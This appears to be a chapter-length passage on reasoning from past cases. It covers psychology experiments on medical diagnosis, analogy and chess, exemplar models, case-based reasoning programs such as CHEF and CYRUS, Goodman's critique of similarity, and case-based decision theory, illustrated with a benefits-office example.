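In *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge* (1988), Norman, Brooks and colleagues showed general practitioners photographs of skin disorders and asked how typical each photograph was. At least four weeks later, the doctors diagnosed 32 photographs, half of which they had seen in the first session.

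| Kind of photograph | Errors if seen before | Errors if new |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of the disorder | 31% | 46% |
| Atypical | 48% | 60% |

Seeing the same photograph once, about a month earlier, reduced errors by a fifth to a third. But only three to six doctors rated each photograph, and recognising an identical picture is easier than drawing on the memory of a similar patient.

In three experiments reported in *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task*, Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) found that residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders more accurately after seeing similar cases in the same setting. A similar case helped more than a dissimilar case of the same disorder. If the earlier case had merely brought the disorder to mind, both should have helped equally. The effect was still there after two weeks, and it didn't depend on whether the doctors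 gave a quick first impression or argued for alternatives first. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* estimates that similarity to a particular earlier example accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in the dermatology studies.

These experiments show that individual cases can influence doctors even when nobody asks them to recall any, which Klein's interviews couldn't show. The influence can also be harmful. Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, taught people rules for diagnosing skin disorders and found that the examples used in teaching considerably biased later diagnoses, even though people also had the rules.

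In *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Hatala, Norman and Brooks taught 41 medical students and 27 residents in one of two sessions to test whether the examples used would affect how participants later read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in related work by Hatala's group, matching only the context of an earlier case was enough to influence readings. Doctors may therefore respond to features as irrelevant as the hair colour in Aamodt and Plaza's example.

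HealthDay's *Availability Bias Has Role in Residents' Medical Errors* describes an experiment by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues in which recent cases misled second-year residents. After working on one set of patients, the residents diagnosed eight more. Four of these had symptoms like those of earlier patients, and the residents tended to give them the earlier diagnosis. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* reports that they scored 1.55 out of 4 for accuracy on these cases. The residents did better when the researchers made them list the findings for and against their first answer, any expected findings that were missing, and other possible diagnoses. This resembles Schön's advice to test a comparison before trusting it.

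The medical results don't conflict. Monteiro and colleagues point out that most experiments in which earlier cases do harm use cases that resemble the new patient but have a different diagnosis. In the dermatology experiments, the similar cases usually had the right diagnosis. People give the earlier answer more often in both kinds of experiment, and the researcher's choice of cases largely determines whether that answer is correct.

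Sheldon, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning strategy impacts medical diagnostic reasoning in early learners*, isolated the effect of wording. They taught 55 undergraduates the symptoms of four psychiatric disorders and then gave them practice cases. Each test case fitted two disorders equally well, with two symptoms of each. The symptoms of one disorder were described in words from a practice case (such as a patient following something with her eyes that nobody else can see), and those of the other in new words. Students rated the disorder with the familiar wording as more probable, especially if they had practised recalling the earlier cases. The researchers count this preference as successful transfer of learning, but it could just as well be a bias, because the symptoms supported both diagnoses equally.

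How the influence of cases changes with experience is less clear. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that 12 preclinical medical students did better when they relied on similarity, especially with atypical cases, whereas residents did better when they analysed the features. Monteiro and colleagues gave cases to 32 medical students and slightly larger groups of residents and staff physicians, then tested them on new cases that two diagnoses fitted equally well. Students gave one of the two diagnoses 73% of the time without a related earlier case and 84% to 94% of the time with one. Residents and staff physicians did so about 98% of the time either way.

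These results do not establish that experts stop using cases. The experienced doctors had almost no room to improve, and the researchers chose this scoring method after seeing the results. They also reported that specific similarity had no effect, but the printed statistics are inconsistent. One F value (the variation between groups relative to the variation within them) is 7.28, which would be highly significant in a sample of that size, yet the p-value beside it is 0.28. Experts may also draw on so many cases that adding one makes little difference.

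### When only the solution is similar

The new patient usually looked like an earlier one in the medical experiments. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied situations that look different but have the same solution. They used a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it will also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays will harm neither. The doctor can solve this by aiming several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

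Some people first read about a general attacking a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all of them have mines that only a large force would set off. The general therefore divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak gave these approximate solution rates:

| What people received | Found the solution |
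|---|---|
| No story | 10% |
| The story | 30% |
| The story and a hint to use it | 75% |

Most people could therefore match the rays to the soldiers and the tumour to the fortress once they knew the story was relevant. Without the hint, most failed to use a story they had read only minutes before, so their difficulty was mainly with retrieving it. The two problems are structurally similar, because the same relations make the solution work in both, but they have little surface similarity, meaning likeness in wording or visible features.

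Comparing two stories with the same solution makes people more likely to use that solution later. Louis Alfieri and colleagues combined 57 experiments in *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (2013) and found a moderate average benefit from comparing cases. But comparison also lets people extract a general lesson, so this benefit isn't evidence for Schön's claim that examples carry over without one.

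Kevin Dunbar objected that laboratory studies understate how well people find remote analogies. He and Isabelle Blanchette studied newspaper coverage of a debate over Quebec's independence and found that politicians and journalists drew most of their analogies from outside politics. People clearly do find remote analogies in ordinary life. But newspapers contain only the analogies that somebody thought of, so we can't tell from them how many useful ones everyone missed.

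Experience changes which similarities people notice. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems. The undergraduates tended to group problems that involved the same objects, such as springs or sloping surfaces. The doctoral students grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, and might put a spring problem with a slope problem because conservation of energy solved both.

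This fits Kuhn's claim that students learn to see one physics problem as like another. It doesn't show that the doctoral students were remembering particular problems, since they could name the principles and may have sorted by those. The difference between experts and novices is also less sharp than the sorting suggests. In 1989, Pamela Hardiman, Robert Dufresne and Jose Mestre found that surface features could also influence experts, and that some novices relied on principles and were better at solving problems than other novices.

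### A familiar solution in the way

Recognising a good solution can also make experts miss a better one. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested this in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008) with chess positions that could be won by a familiar sequence or by a shorter, less well-known one. They asked players to find the shortest win. They also used similar positions in which the familiar sequence didn't work, to check that the players could find the shorter one.

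Many strong players found the shorter win only when the familiar one was unavailable. The familiar solution reduced their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations less skilled. The best players were the least affected.

In a companion experiment, players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares used in the familiar one. A remembered solution can determine what someone notices, even when they are trying to look elsewhere. The officer on the overpass may have had the same trouble, since his first ideas all involved rescue equipment and he never thought of a plain rope.

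### Exemplar models

An exemplar model is a precise account of how someone could classify new things using only stored examples. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed one in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978). Their model calculates how similar a new item is to a stored one by assigning 1 to each feature that matches and a number between 0 and 1 to each that doesn't, then multiplying these numbers together. The number for a mismatch is smaller if the person pays more attention to that feature.

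Robert Nosofsky extended the model in 1986 to features that vary by degree. In a common version, the distance between a new item x and a stored item y is

d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

where x₁ and y₁ are the values of the first feature and w₁ is the attention it receives. Similarity decreases with distance:

s(x, y) = e^(−c·d(x, y))

where a larger c makes it decrease faster. The probability of putting x in category A is then the sum of its similarities to all stored items in A, divided by the sum of its similarities to all stored items.

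The benefits office illustrates the simpler version. Suppose the official treats any delay of more than seven days as long, and that each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. Application N (long delay, ill, no reminder) has one mismatch with cases 1, 3 and 4, two with case 5 and three with case 2. Its similarity is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.44 to the granted cases and 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 to the refused ones. The model gives a 68% chance that the official will grant it. This calculation predicts what someone following past decisions would do, and doesn't include how well those decisions turned out.

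Because the numbers multiply, similarity drops quickly with each further mismatch, so one close match can outweigh many partial ones. Medin and Schaffer found evidence of this by teaching people small categories of figures. People more easily learned a figure that closely resembled two others in its category than one that was nearer the category's average but closely resembled figures in the other category.

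J. David Smith and John Paul Minda questioned how far such results generalise in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000). Many of the experiments used the same category structure, with only nine training items, which were hard to summarise. People may memorise the items in such a task but rely more on a general impression when categories are larger and more orderly.

### Beyond the range of the stored cases

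An exemplar model works especially poorly for items outside the range of its examples. Suppose the official classifies applications only by how late they are, with w = 1 and c = 0.5. The model gives a 73% chance of refusal for an application thirteen days late, just past the longest delay on file. It gives the same chance for application L, at sixty days, and for one a year late. Beyond twelve days, each extra day reduces the similarity to every stored case by the same proportion, so the probability doesn't change.

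In *Extrapolation* (1997), Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel tested whether people behave this way. Participants saw a horizontal bar and learned to predict the length of another. The relationship between the two lengths was linear, exponential or quadratic. After training on a limited range of lengths, participants made predictions for bars outside that range.

If a person had learned that 50 goes with 110, 60 with 130 and 70 with 150, pure recall would give about 150 for a new value of 90, because 70 is the nearest stored value. Averaging several stored answers couldn't give more than 150 either. But the participants' predictions went well beyond the answers they had learned and followed the general shape of each function, with some systematic errors. Giving participants more distinct examples within the training range made no difference.

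The researchers compared several models, and the one that fitted best combined recall with a simple rule. It finds the nearest stored example, works out the slope from neighbouring examples, and continues in a straight line:

prediction = recalled answer + slope × (new value − nearest stored value)

Here the slope is (150 − 130)/(70 − 60) = 2, so the prediction for 90 is 150 + 2 × 20 = 190, which is correct if the relation is a straight line. If the relation is a curve that keeps getting steeper, the prediction is too low. People can use this method to predict beyond their cases, but only by assuming that the nearby trend continues.

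Extrapolating on that assumption can be worse than not extrapolating. Cases 3 and 4 in the benefits office are two days apart, and their results are 6 and −4. A line through them would predict a result of −244 for L, on a scale that stops at −10. The cases also differ in illness, reminder and decision, so the slope between them is almost no evidence of the effect of delay. The participants with the bars, by contrast, had only one quantity to consider and received an accurate answer after each training trial.

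People also differ in whether they extrapolate. McDaniel and colleagues found in *Individual Differences in Learning and Transfer* (2014) that some participants extended the relation beyond the training range, while others kept giving answers close to those they had learned. Both kinds of learner could do well during training, so their performance on familiar examples didn't show who would do well on new ones.

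## Case-based reasoning programs: retrieving and adapting a case

A case-based reasoning program usually has to do more than an exemplar model, which only puts a new item in a category. The old solution may not fit the new problem, in which case the program or its user has to change it and test whether the new version works.

### From reminding to a four-step cycle

Case-based programs grew out of research on memory by Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale. In *Dynamic Memory* (1982), he asked why one event reminds people of another. In one example, a man complains that his wife never cooks his steak as rare as he wants it. This reminds a friend of a barber in England who once wouldn't cut the friend's hair as short as he wanted. Steaks and haircuts look nothing alike, but both men asked for something extreme and got a milder version. Schank thought people organise episodes partly by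 the goals involved and by what went wrong. He called memory dynamic because each new episode can change how a person organises the old ones.

Janet Kolodner, who worked in Schank's group, used his theory to build CYRUS, a program that answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Aamodt and Plaza consider CYRUS the first program that might be called a case-based reasoner. It grouped similar events under a "generalised episode", which listed the features they all shared and indexed the features that distinguished them.

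In the benefits office's files, for example, cases 1 and 3 could go under a generalised episode for ill applicants whose late applications the office granted. The index would lead from "no reminder" to case 1 and from "reminder" to case 3. A search for a case similar to application N, whose applicant was ill and had no reminder, would reach this group through the illness and then case 1 through the missing reminder. CYRUS created such groups automatically whenever a new event shared a feature with a stored one. But events differ in so many ways that the index could grow explosively, so the program indexed them by only a small vocabulary of features.

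Several later programs adopted this kind of memory. By the early 1990s, companies were using case-based programs. Aamodt and Plaza describe one at Lockheed that helped workers choose which aircraft parts to heat together in a large oven. The task had almost no theory behind it, and only a few experienced people could do it well. At General Dynamics, a rule-based program for choosing and fitting ship valves had proved brittle and hard to maintain, so the company built a case-based one. In about ten months, the new program handled 20,000 irregular problems and reduced costs by about 10%.

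These examples support Leake's argument that cases are useful where rules are hard to obtain. However, the 10% saving is relative to manual procedures, so it doesn't show that the cases did better than the rules. The developers at General Dynamics also used the old rules to organise the cases.

In their 1994 survey, Aamodt and Plaza described what such programs do as a cycle of four steps:

1. **Retrieve** the most similar case or cases.
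2. **Reuse** what they contain to propose a solution to the new problem.
3. **Revise** the solution by testing it and repairing any faults.
4. **Retain** whatever is likely to help with future problems.

General knowledge can support any of these steps. A program that diagnoses patients, for example, might have a model of anatomy as well as records of earlier patients.

### Retrieving a case

A program must first select which features of the new problem to use. It may ignore some, infer others that the user did not enter, or prompt the user about them. PROTOS, built by Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter, prompted its user to explain any unfamiliar feature by linking it to concepts already in its knowledge base. The program then searches for plausible cases and chooses the best one.

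One simple way to choose is to calculate a distance. For late applications, the distance could be

distance = (days apart)/10 + 1 for each yes-or-no feature that differs

and the similarity

similarity = 1/(1 + distance)

Two identical applications have a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1, and the similarity approaches 0 as the distance grows. Application N was nine days late, and its applicant was ill and had no reminder. Case 1 matches on illness and reminder but was two days late, so the distance is 7/10 = 0.7 and the similarity is 1/1.7, or about 0.59.

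| Case | Days apart ÷ 10 | Yes-or-no features that differ | Distance from N | Similarity to N | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.59 | granted |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.29 | refused |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.48 | granted |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.43 | refused |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.38 | granted |

Case 1 is nearest, so a program that retrieves one case would choose it. A program can instead retrieve every case above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, it would return cases 1, 3 and 4 for N and none for L, the application that came sixty days late.

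This ranking depends on numbers someone chose. If the formula divided the days by 5 instead of 10, case 3 would be nearest to N, with a similarity of 0.45 against 0.42 for case 1. If it still divided by 10 but added only 0.2 for a difference in illness, case 4 would be nearest, with a similarity of 0.67, and the program would offer the official a refusal instead of a grant.

### Goodman's objection

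Nelson Goodman objected that judging similarity always requires someone to make this kind of choice, which is also a problem for Schön's seeing-as. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman (1970) considers several ways to define similarity without such a choice. If sharing one property is enough, everything is similar to everything else, and if two things must share all their properties, no two things are similar.

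Goodman shows that counting shared properties, an obvious alternative, makes any two things equally alike if every grouping of things counts as a property. N and the five old cases make six things. A grouping that contains both N and case 1 may or may not include each of the other four, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such groupings. There are also 16 that contain both N and case 2. In general, any two of n things share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so by this count N is no more like case 1 than it is like case 2.

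Most of these properties are silly, such as being N, case 1 or case 4. Counting only genuine properties would be better, but then someone has to decide which ones are genuine. W. V. Quine (1969), another American philosopher, made much the same point when he wrote that counting leaves us with "the unpromising task of settling what to count as a property".

Goodman also considers counting only important properties, but objects that importance changes with context and interests. At an airport check-in, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured red with a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person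 should group the first with the third.

Goodman also argues that once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. To say that N and case 1 are similar in that both applicants were ill is just to say that both were ill. So the similarity of the two cases can't explain why the office should treat them alike, although the illness might.

He makes a related point about prediction. Whatever happens next will be like the past in some way, just as any new point on a graph lies on some curve through the earlier points. Leake's assumption that similar problems have similar solutions is therefore less informative than it sounds, because anyone who can decide afterwards which similarities count can make it true.

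Goodman accepts that talk of similarity is clear enough in ordinary life, where context usually determines which respects matter. A distance formula also specifies them, and more precisely. His objection therefore doesn't rule out case-based retrieval, but it does mean that the formula must be justified by something other than similarity.

### Choosing what counts as similar

#### Weights from knowledge of the task

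People who know the task can choose the features and decide how much each should count. The designers of PATDEX, a German program for technical diagnosis, set several parameters of its similarity measure this way. PROTOS recorded how important each feature of a stored case was to that case's solution. Aamodt's CREEK distinguished between how strongly a feature pointed to a solution and how much its absence mattered.

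CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, used a causal model of the disease. It compared patients mainly by the internal states that explained their symptoms, and secondarily by the symptoms themselves. It could therefore treat two patients with different symptoms as similar if the same internal state explained both sets of symptoms.

This is a good answer to Goodman where such knowledge exists, because the medical model provides a reason for preferring some respects of similarity to others. But it also loses part of the advantage that cases were supposed to have over rules, because if experts can't say which features matter in a field, they can't supply reliable weights for them either.

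A single distance may also be too simple even with good weights, because it is the same in both directions. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that people typically judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. He proposed a measure that allows for this:

similarity of a to b = θ·f(shared features) − α·f(features only a has) − β·f(features only b has)

Here f measures how noticeable or important a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. If α and β differ, the similarity of a to b can differ from that of b to a. This can be useful when comparing cases, because an excuse that justified a ten-day delay would probably justify a two-day delay, but an excuse that justified a two-day delay might not justify a ten-day one.

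#### Weights from results

A program can also learn weights from its own successes and failures. PATDEX kept a table of how relevant each feature was to each diagnosis and adjusted the numbers after feedback. More generally, a program can strengthen the link between a feature and a case when following it turns up a useful case, and weaken the link when the case doesn't help.

The choice then no longer depends on anyone's opinion, but the program needs enough results to learn from. In the benefits office's table, the grants in cases 1 and 3 turned out well, and the grant in case 5 turned out badly. The applicants in cases 1 and 3 were ill and the applicant in case 5 was not, while neither delay nor reminders distinguish the good grants from the bad one. This is some reason to give illness more weight, although three cases are very few.

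The refusals are less informative. Case 2 turned out well and case 4 badly, but case 2 had both a shorter delay and a reminder, so the results can't show which of these mattered. More results might show this, but the program can't learn from any number of results that a flood matters if the table has no column for floods. Learned weights can also become wrong when the situation changes, for example if a new law makes illness irrelevant.

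#### Matching relations

In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a theory of analogy called structure mapping. It distinguishes attributes, which describe a single object, from relations between objects. Her best-known example compares an atom to the solar system, with the nucleus as the sun and the electrons as planets. People carry over relations, such as that the sun attracts the planets and that the planets revolve around it, but not attributes, such as that the sun is yellow and hot.

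When people compare an atom to the solar system, they don't carry over every relation. The sun is hotter than the planets, but people don't infer that the nucleus is hotter than the electrons. Gentner proposes that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The sun's attraction and greater mass help explain why the planets revolve around it, but its temperature doesn't.

Structure mapping can find similarities that the distance formula misses, such as the one between application F and the applications from people who were ill. The flood corresponds to the illness, and the causal relations are identical if each event kept the applicant from posting the form on time.

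This is the most ambitious of the replies to Goodman, because it offers a preference among respects that doesn't have to be worked out anew for each task. But a program can match only the relations in the descriptions it receives. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1992 that programs of this kind depend on programmers to describe both situations in just the way that brings out the analogy. If the official had recorded only that F's applicant lived near a river, the program would have nothing to match.

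A matching system of relations may also be the wrong basis for a decision. A long holiday can keep someone from posting a form just as illness can, with the same causal relations, but few offices would accept it as an excuse. Structure mapping finds the parallel, but the official needs another reason to treat a holiday differently.

Comparing relations takes more work than comparing features. Some programs therefore quickly compare features to find a few candidates, then compare relations only for those. Such a program could miss a case that is similar only in its relations, much as most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed to think of the fortress story when they read the tumour problem.

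### A run of CHEF

Once a program has retrieved a case, the simplest way to reuse it is to copy the solution. This may be enough when the solution is just a category, such as "grant" or "refuse", but more complex solutions usually need changes. Kristian Hammond's *CHEF* (1986) described a program that made new recipes by changing old ones and learned from both its failures and its successes. Hammond's best-known example involves beef and broccoli.

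1. A user asks CHEF for a stir-fried dish with beef and broccoli.
2. CHEF has no such recipe, so it retrieves one for beef with green beans.
3. It replaces the beans with broccoli and makes the smaller changes that this requires, such as adding a step to cut up the broccoli.
4. It tests the new recipe in a simulation of cooking. The broccoli comes out soggy.
5. It traces the cause through the rules of the simulation. Stir-frying the beef releases liquid, and the broccoli goes soggy because it is cooking in that liquid.
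6. It recognises this as a general kind of failure, in which a side effect of one step spoils the conditions that another step needs at the same time. CHEF has several general repairs for this kind of failure, such as getting rid of the side effect or doing the two steps separately.
7. It stir-fries the beef and the broccoli separately and combines them afterwards.
8. It stores the repaired recipe, together with a warning about the failure.

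Hammond's *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail* emphasises explaining a failure because a program can use the explanation to choose between repairs. Observing that the broccoli is soggy isn't enough to decide what to change. If the broccoli was in the pan too long, the cook should shorten the cooking time, but if liquid from the beef made it soggy, separating the ingredients is a better remedy.

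The explanation also affects what CHEF learns. The program stores a failure under the features that predict it, and a successful recipe under the goals it meets and the problems it avoids. When a user later asks for stir-fried chicken with snow peas, CHEF predicts that liquid from the meat will cause the same problem, so it starts from the repaired beef and broccoli recipe, even though that recipe contains neither chicken nor snow peas.

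CHEF clearly carried a lesson over from one case to another, but it needed a good deal of general knowledge to do so, including that chicken also releases liquid and that snow peas should also be crisp. Hammond supplied both this knowledge and the simulation. If the simulation had lacked a rule about liquid, CHEF would have classified the first recipe as a success and stored it for reuse. The demonstrations also use chosen examples, so they show that the method can work but not how often it would work in a real kitchen.

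Aamodt and Plaza note that a solution is usually evaluated outside the program, when someone applies it or an expert judges it. This can take a while. A medical treatment, for example, may take months to succeed or fail. The program can store the case in the meantime, but it has to mark the case as untested so that nobody assumes the recommended solution has been shown to work.

### Altering the solution or replaying the reasoning

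CHEF altered an old solution to fit a new problem, a method Aamodt and Plaza call transformational reuse. The program finds the differences between the new problem and the old one, then applies rules for changing the solution to suit each difference. It doesn't need a record of how anyone arrived at the old solution. CASEY similarly used the differences between two patients to adapt the explanation of one patient's illness to the other's.

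In derivational reuse, the program instead repeats the old reasoning with the new facts. This requires a fuller record, including the goals, the alternatives considered, the reasons for each choice and the failed attempts. Suppose a clerk once sent a parcel by sea because it contained a battery that the airline wouldn't carry. A program that altered the old plan might change the address and send the new parcel by sea again. If it replayed the reasoning, it would check whether the new parcel contains a battery and, if not, consider air freight.

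Analogy/Prodigy, a planning program of the early 1990s, tried the choices that had succeeded before and avoided those that had failed. If the old plan stopped working, the program went back to ordinary planning.

Replaying is safer when an old decision depended on a condition that no longer holds, because the program checks that condition. But replaying works only if somebody recorded the real reasons for the decision. The benefits office's table contains decisions without reasons, so an official could copy or alter them but couldn't replay them. People can't always give their reasons. For example, the fire officer credited a sixth sense for ordering his crew out. If someone invents a justification afterwards, the program could check the wrong condition.

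### Coverage and reachability

CHEF could adapt the recipe for beef with green beans to make a broccoli dish because it had methods for substituting vegetables and repairing the result. Without them, it could have used the recipe only for beef with green beans.

Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, give exact terms for this. The coverage of a case is the set of problems that a system can use it to solve. The reachability of a problem is the set of cases that the system can use to solve it. Nobody can list every problem that might come up, so Smyth and Keane estimate both from the case base, treating each stored case c as an example of a problem:

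Coverage(c) = {c′ in the case base : adapting c solves c′}

Reachable(c) = {c′ in the case base : adapting c′ solves c}

Neither definition uses similarity, so a case covers a problem if the system can adapt it to that problem, regardless of how similar the two look.

Suppose the benefits office reuses an old decision only if both yes-or-no features match and the delays are at most three days apart. It then can't reuse any of its old decisions for N. Case 1 matches on both features, but its delay differs by seven days. Case 3 differs by only one day but had a reminder, and case 4 differs by three days but its applicant wasn't ill. Adding fifty more files like case 5 wouldn't change this. But if the office worked out how to allow for a missing reminder, it could use case 3 for N without adding any files. It still couldn't use case 1, the most similar case by the distance formula.

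The office could also solve its problem by storing a case very close to N, but that would help only with applications near the new case. A better method of adaptation can make many stored cases useful for a wider range of applications. In an unfamiliar situation there is no close case to retrieve, so the store's usefulness depends on how well the system can adapt distant ones.

Applying old cases to a wider range of new ones is an advantage only if the adaptation method is sound. If reminders matter a great deal, an official who ignores them can apply old decisions to more applications and get more of them wrong.

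Because the nearest case may be hard to adapt, some researchers design retrieval to look for adaptable cases instead. This also partly answers Goodman's question about which respects matter when judging similarity. On this view, a respect matters if the system doesn't know how to handle a difference in it.

### When more cases make a system worse

Smyth and Keane's main concern was how to delete cases. A program with more cases is more likely to find one that needs little adaptation, but it also has more to search. If the extra searching takes more time than the better cases save, adding cases makes the program slower overall. Researchers call this the swamping problem.

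One way to limit the store is to delete cases that don't save enough time. Steven Minton had proposed a measure of this for other learning programs:

utility = (how often the item is used × average saving) − cost of checking whether it applies

This measure suits a program that can solve every problem from first principles and uses stored knowledge only to go faster. CASEY, for instance, could use its slow causal model when its cases failed. A purely case-based program has no other method, so if it deletes a rarely used case that no other case can replace, it permanently loses the ability to solve some problems.

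To avoid this, Smyth and Keane sort cases into four kinds:

- **Pivotal:** no other stored case can solve the problem this one solves.
- **Auxiliary:** another case already covers everything this one covers, and more.
- **Support:** the case belongs to a group with the same coverage, so the system needs only one member of the group.
- **Spanning:** the case links areas that other cases cover, and the system needs it only if it loses one of those other cases.

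Their method, footprint deletion, removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases last.

A test of footprint deletion used a program that valued houses and flats. The program started with 50 cases and could already solve all 160 test problems. It stored new cases as it worked, but once it had 75, it had to delete one for each new case. With footprint deletion, the program could still solve all the problems at the end. Its ability fell to 86% of the original level with random deletion, and to 80% with deletion by utility, which removes the cases that save the least time.

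Of the original 50 cases, 20 were pivotal, 25 were support cases in seven groups, and five were auxiliary. The 20 pivotal cases plus one from each support group, 27 in total, should have been enough to solve everything. When Smyth and Keane allowed the program just over 25 cases, it reached about 90% of its full ability with footprint deletion and about 60% with either of the other methods.

This was a small test in one field. Smyth and Keane also state their assumption that the stored cases are a good sample of future problems, which is important for new situations. If the problems change, a case that looked redundant may turn out to have been the only useful starting point. *Remembering to Add*, a later paper, proposes choosing which cases to add instead of which to delete, but a developer still has to judge what future problems will be like.

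Coverage also doesn't reflect the value of repeated evidence. Fifty similar grants that all turned out well are better evidence for granting the next one than a single success. If one of them could supply the decision for all the others, footprint deletion would treat the other 49 as dispensable. A system that follows this policy should therefore record how many cases it deletes and how they turned out.

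Besides slowing retrieval, a large store can cause errors that a faster computer would not fix. Smyth and Keane warn that irrelevant cases can add noise to retrieval and lead a program to choose a worse case. Suppose the benefits office adds a file from another branch, in which an ill applicant without a reminder was twelve days late and the branch refused the application under a stricter policy. The file's distance from N is 0.3 and its similarity is 0.77, so it replaces case 1 as the nearest case. A program that copies the nearest case's decision would now refuse N instead of granting it.

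The issue has come back with language-model agents. Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, reports that Memento, an agent that learns from past attempts, keeps every case without filtering for quality, and that its developers acknowledge the swamping problem. Stocker's system stores a case only after it passes five quality checks.

### The cycle and Schön's account

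In both Aamodt and Plaza's cycle and Schön's account, a reasoner recalls an example, tests a variation of it and ends up with a larger repertoire. The two differ mainly in how the likeness to the example arises, what a test can reveal and whether the problem itself can change.

Schön's professional sees a likeness before being able to explain it, whereas a program that uses a distance formula needs named features before it can compare cases. PROTOS and CASEY also explain their matches, which makes bad comparisons easier to spot, but they can't start from a likeness they have no terms to describe. Programs that retrieve by embeddings come closer to what Schön describes because they don't need named features.

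Revision corresponds to Schön's experiments. CHEF's simulation is a virtual world, like Quist's tracing paper, and has the same limits. CHEF's test of a recipe is a move-testing experiment because it checks whether the change produced the intended dish. The program can also detect some unintended results, such as soggy broccoli, but only if they conflict with a goal it already has.

Quist can also build on a lucky result, as he did when he made the unplanned gallery central to the design. A program that revises a solution only when something has gone wrong would keep a lucky result without detecting that it was lucky. Schank's theory allows for a better approach because it holds that people have reason to remember any surprise, including a pleasant one. To use this idea, a program would have to predict what will happen and compare the prediction with the result, even when the plan succeeds.

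CHEF has to explain a failure before it can choose a repair, whereas Quist can stop as soon as he likes the layout. But CHEF explains the failure by tracing rules it already has, and it doesn't run an experiment to check them. A cook who suspected that liquid from the beef had made the broccoli soggy could fry some broccoli without the beef. This would be a hypothesis-testing experiment in Schön's sense, and the cook might find that the suspicion was wrong.

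The cycle has no separate step for what Schön calls reframing. Revision changes the solution, while the problem normally stays as the user stated it. CHEF can separate the beef from the broccoli, but it can't suggest that the user might prefer a stew. Some programs did examine their own work. Aamodt and Plaza describe the Massive Memory Architecture, which could inspect its past behaviour to improve its problem-solving. This is a kind of reflection, but it concerns how to solve a problem rather than whether the problem is the right one.

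CHEF also bears on Schön's claim that a unique case can help with later ones without first yielding a general principle. When the program moved from beef and broccoli to chicken and snow peas, it reused a particular recipe, but found it through a general warning about meat and crisp vegetables. Without the warning, it might well have started from a recipe that shared more ingredients with the new dish and repeated the mistake. Schön could answer that people needn't work as CHEF does. But CHEF could recognise the same danger in a dish with different ingredients because it could explain why the broccoli went soggy.

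## From past cases to a practical judgement

The benefits official can treat old cases either as evidence of what works or as precedents, so finding similar files doesn't settle what to do. Decision theorists have developed the first approach, and legal theorists have developed the second. Both lead to the same decision on application N, whose applicant was ill, but they lead to different decisions on application F, which was delayed by a flood.

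### Scoring an act by its past results

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a rule for choosing when people can't foresee everything that might happen. A person remembers similar problems, what somebody did about each one, and the result. Each available act a then gets a score:

U(a) = sum of s(p, q) × u(r) over all remembered cases in which somebody chose a

Here p is the new problem, q is an old one, and r is the result of choosing a in q. The similarity s(p, q) is between 0 and 1. The utility u(r) is positive for a result the person would like to repeat and negative for one they would rather avoid. The person chooses the act with the highest score.

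The remembered cases can be other people's. Gilboa and Schmeidler's book restating the theory, *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, describes a couple hiring a nanny. Each letter of reference reports how a candidate did in another household, and the couple give more weight to letters from families like their own. Another example is President Clinton's decision whether to intervene in Bosnia. People in favour cited the Gulf War and people against cited Vietnam. In the theory, the Gulf War raises the score for sending troops and Vietnam lowers it, each in proportion to its similarity to Bosnia.

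For the benefits office, the recorded results can serve as utilities, and the earlier distance formula can supply the similarities. These are the numbers for N:

| Case | Decision | Result | Similarity to N | Similarity × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | granted | 8 | 0.59 | 4.71 |
| 2 | refused | 5 | 0.29 | 1.43 |
| 3 | granted | 6 | 0.48 | 2.86 |
| 4 | refused | −4 | 0.43 | −1.74 |
| 5 | granted | −6 | 0.38 | −2.31 |

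Granting scores 4.71 + 2.86 − 2.31 = 5.26, and refusing scores 1.43 − 1.74 = −0.31, so the official should grant N. An exemplar model also supports granting N, but it counts case 5 in favour of granting because the office granted it, whereas here case 5 counts against granting because the grant turned out badly.

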